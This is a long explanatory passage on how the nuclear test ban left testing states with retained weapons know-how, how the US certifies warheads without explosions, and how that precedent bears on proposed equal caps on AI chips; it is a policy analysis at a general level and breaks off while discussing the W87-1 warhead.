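# The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, retained weapons know-how, and what the precedent implies for equal AI chip caps

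## What does the test ban forbid, and why compare it with a cap on AI chips?

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) prohibits its parties from carrying out any nuclear explosion, whether for weapons or any other purpose. The United Nations General Assembly adopted it in September 1996, and 187 states have signed it, though it is not yet in force. The rule is the same for every signatory, but they started with very different amounts of testing experience. Most have never set off a nuclear explosion, while the United States has set off some 1,054 in tests since 1945, according to the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026), a joint statement by disarmament groups.

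States that had tested for many years kept what they had learned when they stopped, including their measurements, the computer codes they had checked against them, their laboratories and their designers. States without such a record had nothing comparable to keep, and the treaty banned the tests that would have provided it. Critics led by India concluded that an equal ban could have unequal effects. An agreement on artificial intelligence could raise the same objection if it set one limit on computing hardware for parties that begin with very different knowledge. In both cases, the concern is retained know-how, meaning the data, codes, facilities and skilled people that a party keeps after an equal ban or cap takes effect.

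### What a designer learns from an explosion

A thermonuclear warhead, or hydrogen bomb, has two stages. The primary is a fission bomb: conventional explosives squeeze a core of plutonium or enriched uranium until its atoms split in a chain reaction. The energy from the primary then compresses and heats the secondary, where light atoms fuse and drive further fission. This all takes millionths of a second. If the primary releases less energy than the designer expected, or releases it unevenly, the secondary may barely react, and the warhead delivers a small fraction of its intended yield.

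Designers have calculated all this from the start, but their inputs were uncertain. During the decades of testing, laboratories could not reproduce the temperatures and pressures inside an exploding warhead, so designers had to estimate how metals flow, mix and absorb radiation under those conditions. Where the physics was too complicated to compute, their codes used simplified formulas with adjustable numbers. An error that is harmless at one step can grow at the next. A manufactured device also never quite matches its drawing, because it has joints, machining tolerances and parts that age.

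A test explosion let designers check their calculations against a real explosion. Instruments recorded the yield, the timing and the radiation in the instants before the blast destroyed them, and chemists later worked out from the debris how much of the fuel had burned. When the measurements disagreed with the computer code's predictions, designers corrected the code. A test therefore showed whether one device worked, and the corrections also applied to every later design that resembled it and stayed useful after testing ended.

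According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), the nuclear powers historically depended on tests to develop new types of weapon and, to a far lesser extent, to confirm that existing weapons were reliable. A ban therefore mainly hinders the development of new weapons. Nuclear-armed states cannot deploy new models "in full confidence" without a test, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty Fact Sheet* (2017). However, NTI adds that even the treaty's supporters accept that a state may be able to build a simple first fission weapon without testing it.

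*Test simulations*, an analysis of what the ban restricts, places the technical obstacle later, at the hydrogen bomb. For first-generation weapons, it says, the limits would be mostly political, because the state could not demonstrate its bomb and its military planners could not be certain it would work. If that is right, the newcomer's handicap lies mainly in moving from a fission bomb to a two-stage hydrogen bomb. The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) had all taken that step, with tests, before 1996.

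### Article I and the zero-yield line

Under Article I, the treaty's central rule, each state that joins promises not to conduct "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" (Centre for International Law, *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, 1996). It must also prohibit and prevent such explosions anywhere under its jurisdiction or control, and it may not cause, encourage or take part in anyone else's. The words "any other nuclear explosion" rule out blasts for civil purposes such as excavation. Negotiators had already used this wording in 1963 because they reasoned that any nuclear explosion could bring military benefits, whatever its declared purpose.

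The treaty does not define "explosion", and the omission was deliberate, at least on the American side. The US government's article-by-article analysis, preserved in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article I*, records a decision at the start of negotiations that a technical definition was unnecessary and would probably cause problems. The word's meaning has to come from the negotiating record and from what governments have said since. President Bill Clinton announced the US position, zero yield, on 11 August 1995. The Congressional Research Service (2025), the research arm of the US Congress, quotes the State Department's standard: parties must refrain from "any test that produces a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction of any kind".

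In a chain reaction, each atom that splits releases neutrons, which may split more atoms. Let *k* be the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. An assembly is subcritical when *k* is below 1 and supercritical when *k* is above 1. After *n* generations, the rate of fission has changed by a factor of *k*ⁿ. Over a hundred generations, a *k* of 0.9 shrinks the reaction to less than a thirty-thousandth of its starting rate, while a *k* of 1.1 multiplies it nearly 14,000 times. Zero yield forbids any experiment in which *k* rises above 1.

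How widely do states share this reading? The Arms Control Association holds that all the major negotiating parties recognise it. The Deep Cuts Commission's *Preserving the moratorium on explosive nuclear weapons tests* likewise reports that the negotiators agreed on it, but takes this from State Department fact sheets. Such documents are good evidence of how Washington reads Article I and weaker evidence of how Moscow and Beijing do. (Washington has accused both of conducting tests that break the zero-yield standard, and both deny it.)

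The treaty forbids hydronuclear experiments, very small tests in which the chain reaction becomes supercritical only briefly. The nuclear energy they release can be tiny. The treaty does not mention these experiments by name, but their prohibition follows from the words "of any kind" in the State Department's formula, which allow no exception for small tests.

A subcritical experiment may look similar from a distance, since it also combines high explosives with nuclear material, but *k* stays below 1 and the reaction dies away. The United States conducts these experiments at its former test site in Nevada as part of stockpile stewardship, the programme that maintains and certifies its warheads without nuclear explosions. It regards them as lawful, and the Hoover Institution notes that people often call them "zero yield" experiments. The American Institute of Physics quotes the US energy secretary,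 Chris Wright, describing "noncritical" tests, which stop short of a nuclear explosion but examine all the other parts of a weapon to make sure that they "deliver the appropriate geometry" and set up the explosion.

The name "zero yield" is slightly misleading, because according to the US analysis Article I prohibits nuclear explosions but allows some activities that release nuclear energy. The clearest case is laser fusion, in which powerful lasers heat and crush a pellet of fuel a few millimetres across until some of its atoms fuse and release energy extremely fast. The United States told a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 that such a device is not a nuclear explosive, because a suitable vessel can contain the release without being destroyed. For the same reason, it considers the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser that was still being planned when the CTBT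 opened for signature, to be lawful. Some disarmament lawyers wanted a stricter rule. The Lawyers Committee on Nuclear Policy recalls that several groups later tried to bring such fusion experiments under the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which ended up prohibiting "testing" without defining it.

Computer simulation, which involves no nuclear material, comes first in the long US list of activities that the treaty does not prohibit. Under the US interpretation, a state may design, develop and manufacture a new warhead and flight-test its components. It may even prepare a test site for an explosion, because Article I covers only carrying one out.

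This rule is narrower than the preamble suggests. According to the preamble, a halt to nuclear explosions has the effect of "constraining" how far states can develop and improve their nuclear weapons, and it stops work on advanced new kinds, but no article forbids development or improvement as such. The wording reflects a compromise in which, according to the Acronym Institute, France, Britain and the United States refused to make curbs on weapon development an aim of the treaty and accepted them only as a consequence.

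### Two earlier limits

Two earlier treaties restricted nuclear testing but still let weapons designers learn from explosions. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 bans tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not underground. The Kennedy administration had sought a comprehensive ban but could not negotiate one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the Nixon administration negotiated with the Soviet Union in 1974, limits underground tests to 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT and roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

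Under the 1974 agreement, designers on both sides could still check their codes against new measurements every year, as long as they tested underground and below the ceiling. The CTBT would permanently end those measurements. Old measurements are more useful when nobody may lawfully make new ones, which helps explain why unequal knowledge became a central complaint about the CTBT. In form, though, the 1974 agreement more closely resembles a cap on chips, because it sets the same limit for each side and allows testing below it.

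### Four stocks of know-how

The treaty does not require any party to destroy or share what it learned from earlier explosions. That knowledge is held in data, codes, facilities and people, and time affects each differently.

The test archive contains the measurements, films and records of past explosions. Brandon Williams, who heads the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency in charge of US warheads, told a congressional hearing in 2025 that the United States had collected more test data than anyone else. He said this data underpins the scientific basis for confirming the stockpile, and he advised against new tests. The Arms Control Association quotes him in support of the ban, but his remark also supports the critics' premise that a country with less data has less to rely on. The treaty bars states from adding to their archives through new explosions, so a state that joins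 without an archive can get one only if someone gives it the records or it steals them.

Codes are the programs that simulate a warhead from the first detonation to the final yield. They can keep improving after a ban, as computers get faster and physicists replace rough formulas with better ones. But physicists come to trust a code by checking its results against real explosions. Someone who obtained a copy without the archive of test data could run it but would have no good way to tell where it goes wrong.

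Facilities include laboratories, supercomputers, large lasers and chambers for high-explosive experiments, and a party can add as many as it can afford. In the 1990s the Western States Legal Foundation, a group that opposed the US programme, objected that the United States planned to spend billions of dollars on new facilities whose purpose, it said, was to preserve the capacity to maintain, test, modify, design and certify nuclear weapons. That is an opponent's description of the motive, but there is little dispute about the substance, since the US analysis itself lists most of the same kinds of experiment as lawful under the treaty.

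The people are the designers, engineers and experimenters. Much of their knowledge is tacit, meaning that they learned it by doing and cannot fully write it down. An example is a feel for whether an odd line on an old recording came from a real physical effect or a bad cable. As these people retire, a state could in principle keep every record and still lose much of its advantage, because records are of little use if nobody can interpret them.

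### One limit for every party's chips

AI chips are specialised processors that do the arithmetic behind modern AI. Developers link thousands of them for a training run, the long computation that fits a model to its data, and measure the run's size in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. An equal chip cap is a proposed rule that would give each party to an agreement the same limit on this hardware. In effect, it would limit computing speed. At 10²⁰ FLOP per second, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes about 116 days. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, one of which sets its ceilings at exactly that speed and run size. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and, unlike the CTBT, would also restrict research. No equal chip cap is in force. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping promised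 more cooperation on AI when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. The licensing rule that Washington issued days before the meeting, described in the Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, is a one-sided export control. OpenAI's proposal of 30 November, described in Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), would limit what AI systems can do, not how many chips anyone holds. If two parties did accept an equal cap, the more experienced one would keep its records of past training runs, software, data centres and engineers, and might get far more out of the same chips. But both could keep experimenting under the cap, whereas the CTBT bars its parties from experimenting with nuclear explosions.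 That freedom might help the less experienced party catch up, or it might help the leader pull further ahead.

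## How can a state certify a warhead without exploding one?

The United States last tested a nuclear weapon in September 1992, and as of 2006 it had not deployed a new warhead design since 1989, according to a workshop summary from the Union of Concerned Scientists (2006). Its warheads use decades-old designs, and many contain newer parts. Every year, the government has to decide without a test explosion whether they would still work.

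The United States certifies its warheads without nuclear test explosions through stockpile stewardship, a programme carried out mainly by three national laboratories. Los Alamos and Livermore design the nuclear parts of warheads, and Sandia handles most of the rest. The programme uses all four stocks of know-how (data, codes, facilities and people), so following it step by step also shows how much of it a state without a testing record could copy.

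Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory describes a continuing process of surveillance, assessment and certification, and refurbishment or replacement. A laboratory certifies a warhead when it enters the stockpile or returns to it after major changes, and assesses it every year while it is in service. Certification and annual assessment draw on the same kinds of evidence.

### Inspection and component tests

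The evidence starts with surveillance. Each year the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) withdraws a sample of warheads from service, and technicians take them apart, mainly at the Pantex plant in Texas. They look for corrosion, cracks, leaks, brittle plastics and chemical changes in the explosives.

Inspecting a sample of warheads can miss a flaw. Suppose one warhead in ten of some type has a hidden flaw and inspectors open ten a year. The chance that all ten are sound, and the flaw goes unnoticed, is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. After three years and thirty warheads, the chance of having missed it falls to about 4 per cent. Surveillance is therefore good at catching common faults and slow ageing, but much weaker at catching rare faults. When inspectors do find a crack, they still have to determine whether it matters.

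Engineers can test most of a warhead's parts directly. Sandia develops as much as 97 per cent of a weapon's non-nuclear components, according to Sandia Lab News, and its engineers qualify them with physical tests and computer models. They can shake, heat or freeze a component, or expose it to radiation from a research reactor, and can keep testing until it breaks. For flight tests, NNSA builds joint test assemblies, which are non-nuclear and do not produce a nuclear reaction, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026).

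The test ban hardly affects any of this, and a state with competent engineers and a modest budget could do much of it. The hard part is what happens after the explosives around the plutonium detonate.

### Implosions that stop short of an explosion

To study that moment, the laboratories build a mock primary, replacing the plutonium with a material that cannot sustain a chain reaction, and implode it. These tests are called hydrodynamic experiments because the material starts to behave like a liquid under the pressure and shock. They create no nuclear yield, according to *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal programmes for Congress. Powerful X-ray machines photograph the moving material, and designers study the images to see whether it is collapsing evenly. A facility at Los Alamos takes images along two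 axes at once.

The substitute does not behave exactly as plutonium would, so the laboratories also run subcritical experiments, which use real plutonium. They do this nearly 1,000 feet under the Nevada desert, at the Principal Underground Laboratory for Subcritical Experimentation (PULSE). *Answers from underground* (Gibson, 2025), an article in Los Alamos's own magazine, quotes the physicist Chris Frankle calling the experiments "our only source of ground truth on explosively driven plutonium".

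In the first experiments, crews mined an alcove for each device, set the device off there, then filled the alcove with grout. The work became more repeatable in 2003, when the site installed Cygnus, a pair of X-ray sources. Crews now place the device in a steel vessel next to Cygnus, which takes high-resolution images of the implosion. Physicists use the images to measure the metal's motion, changes in its density and the symmetry of its collapse. The crew then permanently seals the used vessel at the end of a tunnel, which frees the room for the next experiment.

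The United States does not conduct subcritical experiments often. NNSA carried out the 34th at the Nevada site on 14 May 2024, according to Kimball's *U.S. Conducts 34th Subcritical Nuclear Experiment* (2024). It was still the most recent publicly known one in November 2025, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025). Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Chronology of a subcrit* (2025) says that preparing and carrying out a single experiment can take more than five years. The laboratory planned to begin a new series in early 2026, and its test director had been preparing since 2018.

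In February 2026 Los Alamos qualified a six-foot vessel for an upcoming experiment. The vessel meets only a subset of the American engineering code for high-pressure vessels, according to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Nevada National Security Site (NNSS) Cognizant Engineer Activity Report* (2026). In 2024 the board, an independent federal safety watchdog, had questioned whether such vessels would hold in a worst-case failure. The Department of Energy, NNSA's parent department, replied that its tailored approach accounts for the unusual design and operating conditions.

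Cygnus leaves two gaps that the laboratories want to close: how near the imploding plutonium comes to a self-sustaining reaction, and what happens in the last part of the implosion. For the first, a planned machine called ZEUS will send a burst of neutrons through the device as it implodes. The neutrons will split some plutonium atoms, which will emit gamma rays, and physicists will use those rays to work out the reactivity, or how close *k* has come to 1. For the second, a 400-foot accelerator called Scorpius will produce four electron pulses in succession to create a series of images. Los Alamos expects it to be working in the early 2030s. GAO estimates that the three construction projects behind these new test areas will cost roughly $3.3 billion in total and be completed between fiscal years 2030 and 2033.

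Michael Furlanetto, who directs one of those projects, told Gibson that Scorpius would give physicists a better understanding of imploding plutonium than they have ever had. He has an incentive to promote his machine, but if he is even partly right, the United States will learn things about plutonium that it did not learn from 1,054 explosions. Its know-how is still growing under the testing moratorium because the experiments that remain lawful add to it.

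### Reaching the conditions inside a warhead

When a weapon explodes, its material becomes far hotter and denser than anything in a subcritical experiment. Two machines reproduce some of these conditions on a very small scale. Livermore's National Ignition Facility uses a giant laser to fuse pellets of fuel, and Sandia's Z machine releases a huge pulse of electric current.

The Livermore laser was the first facility to achieve ignition, which GAO defines as getting more fusion energy out than the lasers put in. In December 2022 it delivered 2.05 megajoules of laser light and produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy. An experiment in April 2025 produced 8.6 megajoules from 2.08, a little over four times the input. These ratios count only the laser light as input, not the much larger amount of electricity the lasers consume. The 2025 yield was still small, about the energy of two kilograms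 of TNT.

The laser lets physicists check parts of the calculation, such as how very hot matter absorbs radiation or how a fusion reaction spreads through fuel, but it cannot show that a particular warhead works. If the code mispredicts how the fuel pellet behaves, the formulas it used may also be wrong for a warhead.

Keeping the machines running is expensive. The laser is nearly 20 years old and Z nearly 30, and GAO reports that both need work to reduce the risk of catastrophic failure. NNSA has estimated that this work will cost $302 million for the laser and $118 million for Z through roughly 2031. An upgrade to raise the laser's fusion yield would cost another $535 million to $1 billion.

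### How old explosions check new calculations

Each of these experiments covers one part of what happens in a warhead, and only a computer code can combine the results into a prediction of the whole. Livermore's El Capitan supercomputer, which NNSA bought mainly for this work, performed about 1.7 quintillion operations per second on the standard speed test in November 2024, the highest score in the world at the time. Nvidia and HPE are building more machines for Los Alamos, and GAO notes that NNSA now combines its simulations with machine learning. Hardware is only part of the expense. In its *Laboratory Tables* (2026), the Department of Energy requests about $233 million for simulation and computing at Livermore alone in fiscal year 2027.

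A fast computer can still produce a wrong answer, so physicists check their codes against the archive of past tests. They take a device that the United States exploded decades ago, enter its details as built, run the code and compare the output with what the instruments recorded at the time. If the two disagree, they look for the faulty physics and rerun the corrected code on that test and many others. They also use new measurements. Exchange Monitor describes how the laboratories use supercomputers to compare data from subcritical experiments with data from the tests before 1992.

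A computer code that matches an old test may still be wrong, because two errors can cancel out. It may overestimate one effect and underestimate another yet still give the right yield, especially if someone has adjusted its numbers until it did. Physicists therefore want a single set of formulas that matches many different explosions without fresh adjustments for each. Such a match is less likely to be luck when the archived tests are more varied.

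Scientists can also use the archive to judge where a code can be trusted. In an invented example with arbitrary units, three past tests had a design setting *x* of 1, 2 and 3, and gave results *y* of 1, 2 and 3. One code uses the formula *y* = *x*. A second uses *y* = *x* + 0.1(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3). Both match all three tests, because the extra term is zero at each of them. At *x* = 2.5, between two tests, the first code predicts 2.5 and the second about 2.46, so it hardly matters which is right. At *x* = 6, well outside the tests, the first predicts 6 and the second 12, and nothing in the archive shows which is right.

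Real codes have many inputs and contain physical laws that rule out many such alternatives, but the same principle applies. A warhead with slightly aged explosives, or with a replacement part that differs slightly from the original, is very close to a device that the laboratories have exploded. If a code has matched hundreds of explosions, its predictions for such a warhead are well supported. For a design unlike any of those tested, codes that match the same explosions can give different predictions, as the two formulas do, so new warheads are harder to certify than old ones.

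Old test data also need interpretation. Joseph Martz, an engineer who joined Los Alamos in the 1980s, told Gibson that testing had been "the world's biggest shortcut", because the laboratories could detonate a weapon to see if it worked without understanding all the details. The archive is full of measurements that nobody fully explained at the time, and much of stewardship's contribution since 1992 has been to explain them. Congress and the agency also had outsiders examine how the laboratories handle the old records, which the National Research Council's *Review of the DOE National Security Labs' Use of Archival Nuclear Test* (2009) covers.

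A state that never tested could not fully copy the American programme. With enough money, it could build the machines and write a code that matched every laboratory experiment, but it would have no archive of past nuclear tests against which to check the complete calculation.

### Margin over uncertainty

Since 2001 the laboratories have used a framework called quantification of margins and uncertainties, or QMU, to turn their predictions, and some idea of how wrong those predictions might be, into a judgment. The National Academies describe QMU as a way to put numbers on the laboratories' confidence in the critical stages of a weapon.

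Under this method, the laboratory divides the explosion into stages and identifies what each stage needs from the one before. The primary, for example, has to release enough energy to drive the secondary. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, reviewed the method at NNSA's request in 2004 and called these requirements "gates". For each gate, the margin, M, is the difference between the value the laboratory expects and the lowest value that would work. The uncertainty, U, covers the ways either figure could be wrong, including measurement error, gaps in knowledge of the physics and variation between warheads. The laboratory then divides M by U.

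Suppose a stage needs at least 100 units of some quantity and the code predicts 120, so M is 20. If U is 10, then M/U is 2, and the prediction could be wrong by twice the estimated uncertainty before the stage failed. If the warhead ages until the prediction drops to 112, M falls to 12 and, with U unchanged, the ratio falls to 1.2, so the warhead should still work, but with much less room for error.

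The laboratory can raise the margin, perhaps by replacing the aged parts, so that M returns to 20. Or it can leave the warhead as it is and run experiments that narrow the uncertainty. If U falls from 10 to 6, the ratio is 12 divided by 6, which is 2 again, although the warhead is no better than before. Replacing a part can also lower the ratio. If the new part restores M to 20 but comes from an unfamiliar process that raises U to 20, the ratio is 1, down from 1.2 with the aged part.

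A ratio above 1 does not prove that a warhead will work, and it can be converted to a probability only if U is defined. Two laboratories that define U differently could report the same ratio for very different chances of failure. If the possible errors follow a bell curve and U is one standard deviation, a ratio of 2 means that the stage falls short about once in 44 cases. If U is two standard deviations, the same ratio means about once in 32,000.

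They also have to decide how to combine separate sources of error. Suppose one uncertainty is 6 and another is 8. If they are independent, the usual rule is to take the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 10. Someone more cautious might add them and get 14. With a margin of 20, the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 2 under the first rule and about 1.4 under the second. JASON's review distinguished the method from this ordinary kind of error calculation. A gate is a threshold, and a small shortfall there can turn into a large failure later, so designers care most about how close they are to the threshold.

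U may leave out the worst errors. If every code contains the same wrong assumption about how a material behaves, the calculated uncertainty will be too small and the ratio too high. Only a measurement that contradicted the codes' predictions would expose the mistake, and a full explosion was the measurement most likely to do so.

Outside reviewers have mostly approved of the method but worried about how people use it. The National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology* found it "a sound and valuable framework", though the National Research Council, the academies' research arm, made clear that it does not replace older ways of assessing a weapon. Congress had requested that review because of concerns about the method, and asked whether the three laboratories applied it differently. Published accounts of two of the labs differ. *Ideas Underlying Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties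 (QMU)* (Pilch, Trucano and Helton, 2006) describes how Sandia applies it to decisions across a weapon's life cycle, whereas Livermore treats it mainly as a physics assessment of nuclear performance, according to *Applying QMU to Nuclear Weapon Stewardship*.

GAO's *Nuclear Weapons*, a 2006 audit, criticized NNSA's management more than the mathematics of the method. It found that NNSA's plans did not properly connect the scientific work to the method and that its milestones were unclear. NNSA had also set no formal requirements for technical reviews and had no adequate way to measure the laboratories' performance. These administrative failures matter because the method's results depend heavily on what experts agree to count as uncertainty.

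### The yearly letters and the yearly bill

At the end of each yearly cycle, the directors of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia each write to the secretary of energy to say whether they still consider the warheads safe and reliable, according to the National Academies. They must also give an opinion on whether the country needs to resume nuclear testing in the following year. So far, the government has continued to judge that it does not need explosive tests to ensure that its weapons are safe, secure and effective, and GAO notes that the moratorium rests on this assessment.

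The directors have a stake in concluding that stewardship works, since that also supports their budgets. But they must say every year whether a test is needed, and a director who had lost confidence could hide it only by signing a misleading letter. That is a stronger safeguard than a one-off certificate, though outsiders cannot check the classified evidence behind the letters.

The money comes from an account called Weapons Activities, which also pays for factories, security and new production, so the account's total is a poor measure of what certification alone costs. The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) gives the breakdown.

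| Weapons Activities, selected lines | Enacted, fiscal year 2026 | Requested, fiscal year 2027 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpile research, technology and engineering | $3.31 billion | $4.57 billion | +38% |
| Stockpile management | $5.91 billion | $6.46 billion | +9% |
| Production modernisation | $5.33 billion | $8.79 billion | +65% |
| Whole account | $20.38 billion | $27.44 billion | +35% |

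The research line funds most of the experiments and computing needed to certify warheads this way, and it makes up about a sixth of the account in both years. A separate law added $3.89 billion to the whole account, most of it for use in fiscal year 2026. The 2027 figures are only a request. In July 2026 a House committee's spending bill would have given NNSA as a whole $27.07 billion of the $32.80 billion it requested. The agency's laboratories, plants and sites employ about 60,000 people, according to the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. Exchange Monitor found no line for nuclear weapons testing in the request.

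Even NNSA may not know the full cost of the science. In 2024 it drew up a plan with 46 investments in research facilities over twenty years, but GAO found that it had not fully assessed the cost of the staff, equipment and materials they would need. The laboratories' contractors had estimated that the extra staff alone would cost $1.2 billion a year. NNSA officials considered the data unreliable and dropped the analysis.

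Production is growing faster than research. In written testimony to a House subcommittee in April, Williams (2026), the head of NNSA, said the agency would "no longer be defined solely as a scientific stewardship organization" and would focus on producing weapons. The change revives an old argument about whether the country needed so much science.

### Would exact copies be enough?

People have disagreed since before the test ban about whether to rely on fresh parts, which raise the margin, or on experiments, which shrink the uncertainty. Richard Garwin, a physicist who worked on the first American hydrogen bomb, and Ray Kidder, a weapons physicist at Livermore, argued for remanufacture, in which a factory makes an identical replacement for any part that inspectors find has worn out. Both men wrote extensively on this as an alternative to stockpile stewardship, according to a report for Tri-Valley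 CAREs, a group that monitors the Livermore laboratory. Its author had helped to oversee the stewardship budget at the White House until 1999.

The original design worked when the laboratories exploded it, so a copy that meets the same specification should work too. Nobody has to predict how an altered warhead would behave, so the state relies much less on computer codes. It needs careful inspectors and well-run factories, and can manage with fewer giant lasers. Copying also has an advantage for arms control, because the tools used to understand an old warhead can also help to design a new one, and a programme confined to copying would give designers less opportunity to do that.

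Garwin did not dismiss the science. In a letter, Garwin (1997) wrote that it would be irresponsible to use the improved understanding of weapons to build new versions without testing them. But he thought this understanding could provide "enormous confidence" that surveillance and remanufacture would keep the existing weapons safe and reliable for "many decades or even centuries". The dispute was largely over what the new knowledge should be used for, and how much of it a country needed if it did not plan to change its designs.

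The laboratories reply that exact copies are seldom possible. A supplier closes, a safety rule bans a solvent, or the one machinist who knew how to finish a part retires without writing down the method. The new part may meet the specification and still differ in a way nobody thought to specify. Engineers can test an electrical component to find out whether the difference matters, but the decisive test of a plutonium part would be a nuclear explosion, so they have to judge from computer codes and subcritical experiments.

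The agency's budget documents support them on the practical point. The Department of Energy reports that, for certain components, NNSA has either abandoned the old production processes for safety reasons or not used them for more than 30 years, and that it intends to replace them with new technologies. NNSA is restarting some depleted uranium work after letting the capability lapse. It is also preparing a new microwave process for casting uranium, and is still testing whether the resulting parts meet its requirements. Russ Olson, who manages weapons experiments for Los Alamos in Nevada, told Gibson that the laboratory would need subcritical experiments because it was developing new designs and new manufacturing processes.

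Some officials took this worry further and argued that the old warheads had narrow margins and that every adjustment moved them further from the tested design, until eventually nobody could extend their lives. They used the argument to press for a replacement warhead. An article published by the Arms Control Association quotes it and disagrees, arguing that stewardship had increased confidence in the older weapons over time. In terms of the ratio, the officials thought M shrank with every change, while on the article's account U shrank faster as physicists learned more. Three decades of assessments without a call for testing fit the second view better, although they do not show how long it will hold.

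Defenders of remanufacture reply that the processes are missing because the United States stopped making many of these parts, and that this choice caused some of today's uncertainty. A country that had kept its production lines open would have had fewer unfamiliar materials to worry about. But an exact process is hard to restore after thirty years, so the argument is stronger as advice to a state whose factories are still running than to the United States now.

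Under Garwin's approach, a state would need less computing and fewer experimental machines to maintain an arsenal without testing, but it would still need a design that had already worked. A newcomer with an excellent factory could make every part to specification, but it would be copying a warhead that had never been exploded.

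## Can states that no longer test still develop new warheads?

Since giving up testing, the United States, France and Britain have all started warhead programmes that go beyond copying tested designs. Officials tend to call the results modifications, while critics tend to call them new weapons, and the two sides often mean different things by "new warhead". The phrase can refer to a new casing or delivery role, replaced components, a new design close to tested ones, or a new physical principle.

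### Four meanings of "new warhead"

A new casing or delivery role doesn't change the nuclear explosive package, which is the primary and secondary together. In May 2026, for example, NNSA completed the first production unit of the Mk4B, a new re-entry body for the existing W76 submarine warhead. A re-entry body is the shell that protects a warhead as it falls back through the atmosphere. If non-nuclear flight tests show that the package would survive the journey undamaged, engineers can trust it about as much as before.

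Replaced components are harder to generalise about. A typical weapon has some 4,000 parts, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Future of Nuclear Weapons Without Nuclear Testing*, an article written soon after the treaty opened for signature. A new battery or radar reduces confidence in the weapon only slightly, because engineers can test it directly, but changing the materials of the nuclear package is riskier. The article gives the example of switching from rolled to cast plutonium and using computer models to show that the two are equivalent, and judges that the benefit is not worth the risk.

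A new design close to tested ones changes the package but keeps its materials, dimensions and operating conditions within the range covered by past test explosions. Experts disagree most about this kind of change. According to the same article, a state could design and even build such a weapon but could not have full confidence in it. Before the ban, the United States typically used about six test explosions to develop each new model, and France reportedly used about 22. Designers who cannot test have to seek that confidence in the results of past explosions of other weapons.

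Past tests give very little assurance that a weapon based on a new physical principle will work. The usual example is the nuclear-pumped X-ray laser, in which radiation from a bomb would make thin rods emit beams of X-rays just before the explosion destroyed them. The United States worked on it in the 1980s as a defence against missiles. Fenstermacher, writing in *Science & Global Security*, tentatively estimated that there had been about six X-ray laser tests through 1987. An ordinary American warhead typically needed about six tests in all, but after that many the laser was still a long way from being a weapon.

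### From the B61-11 to the Reliable Replacement Warhead

Within months of the treaty's signing, critics could cite the B61-11 as a significant enhancement made without test explosions, and the Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) notes that people were already doing so. The United States had put an existing bomb, the B61-7, in a hardened case so that it would bury itself in the ground before exploding. A buried explosion sends much more of its energy into the earth, so the bomb could threaten underground bunkers that the older version could not. The military effect was significant, but the nuclear package came from a bomb that the United States had long deployed, and engineers could test the case by dropping it.

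The B61-11 was still in the arsenal in the mid-2020s. NNSA built the first B61-13, a newer variant in the same family, in May 2025, almost a year early. Williams told Congress that it gives the president more options against certain hardened and large-area targets. NNSA (2026) reports that by September 2026 the Y-12 plant in Tennessee had finished all the programme's canned subassemblies, the sealed units that contain the secondary.

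The Reliable Replacement Warhead, which Congress first funded for fiscal year 2005, was a more ambitious project. Officials wanted it because they worried about the old warheads' narrow margins. Cold War designers had tried to get the most yield from the least weight, but their successors could accept a heavier, less efficient device that was more certain to work.

Los Alamos and Livermore produced competing designs, and in March 2007 NNSA chose Livermore's, which drew on a device that the laboratory had exploded in a test but never deployed. JASON reviewed the plans that year and concluded that certification was not yet assured. Congress then withheld the money for further development, and the Obama administration ended the programme in 2009. The project never reached certification, so we don't know whether the laboratories would have succeeded. But they were ready to propose a new design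 fifteen years after their last test, and Congress was able to stop work that the treaty had not prevented.

### France's oceanic warhead

France went further and put a warhead of this kind into service. It used its last nuclear tests, in the Pacific in 1995 and 1996, partly to try out "robust" devices, which are less compact but tolerate small differences in materials and manufacture. The Acronym Institute reports that France also says those six tests let it calibrate its computers for simulated testing. This work led to the oceanic warhead (*tête nucléaire océanique*, or TNO), which went to sea on the M51.2 submarine missile in the mid-2010s and remains in service in 2026. An updated version goes with the M51.3 missile, which entered service in late 2025.

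Of the programmes here, the French one is the best evidence that a state can field a new design without exploding the finished weapon. But France knew that testing was about to end and chose its last explosions with the next warhead in mind, an advantage that a state which stopped testing earlier could not have had.

### The W87-1 and the W93

The United States now has two large warhead programmes at the design stage. One of them, the W87-1, is for the Sentinel, the land-based missile that will replace the Minuteman III, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). NNSA classes it as a modification of the W87, a 1980s warhead, but it will have newly made plutonium cores, or pits. Los Alamos produced the first one fit for the stockpile in October 2024. In Senate testimony in 2025, Hoagland, an NNSA official, described this as re-establishing a dormant capability.

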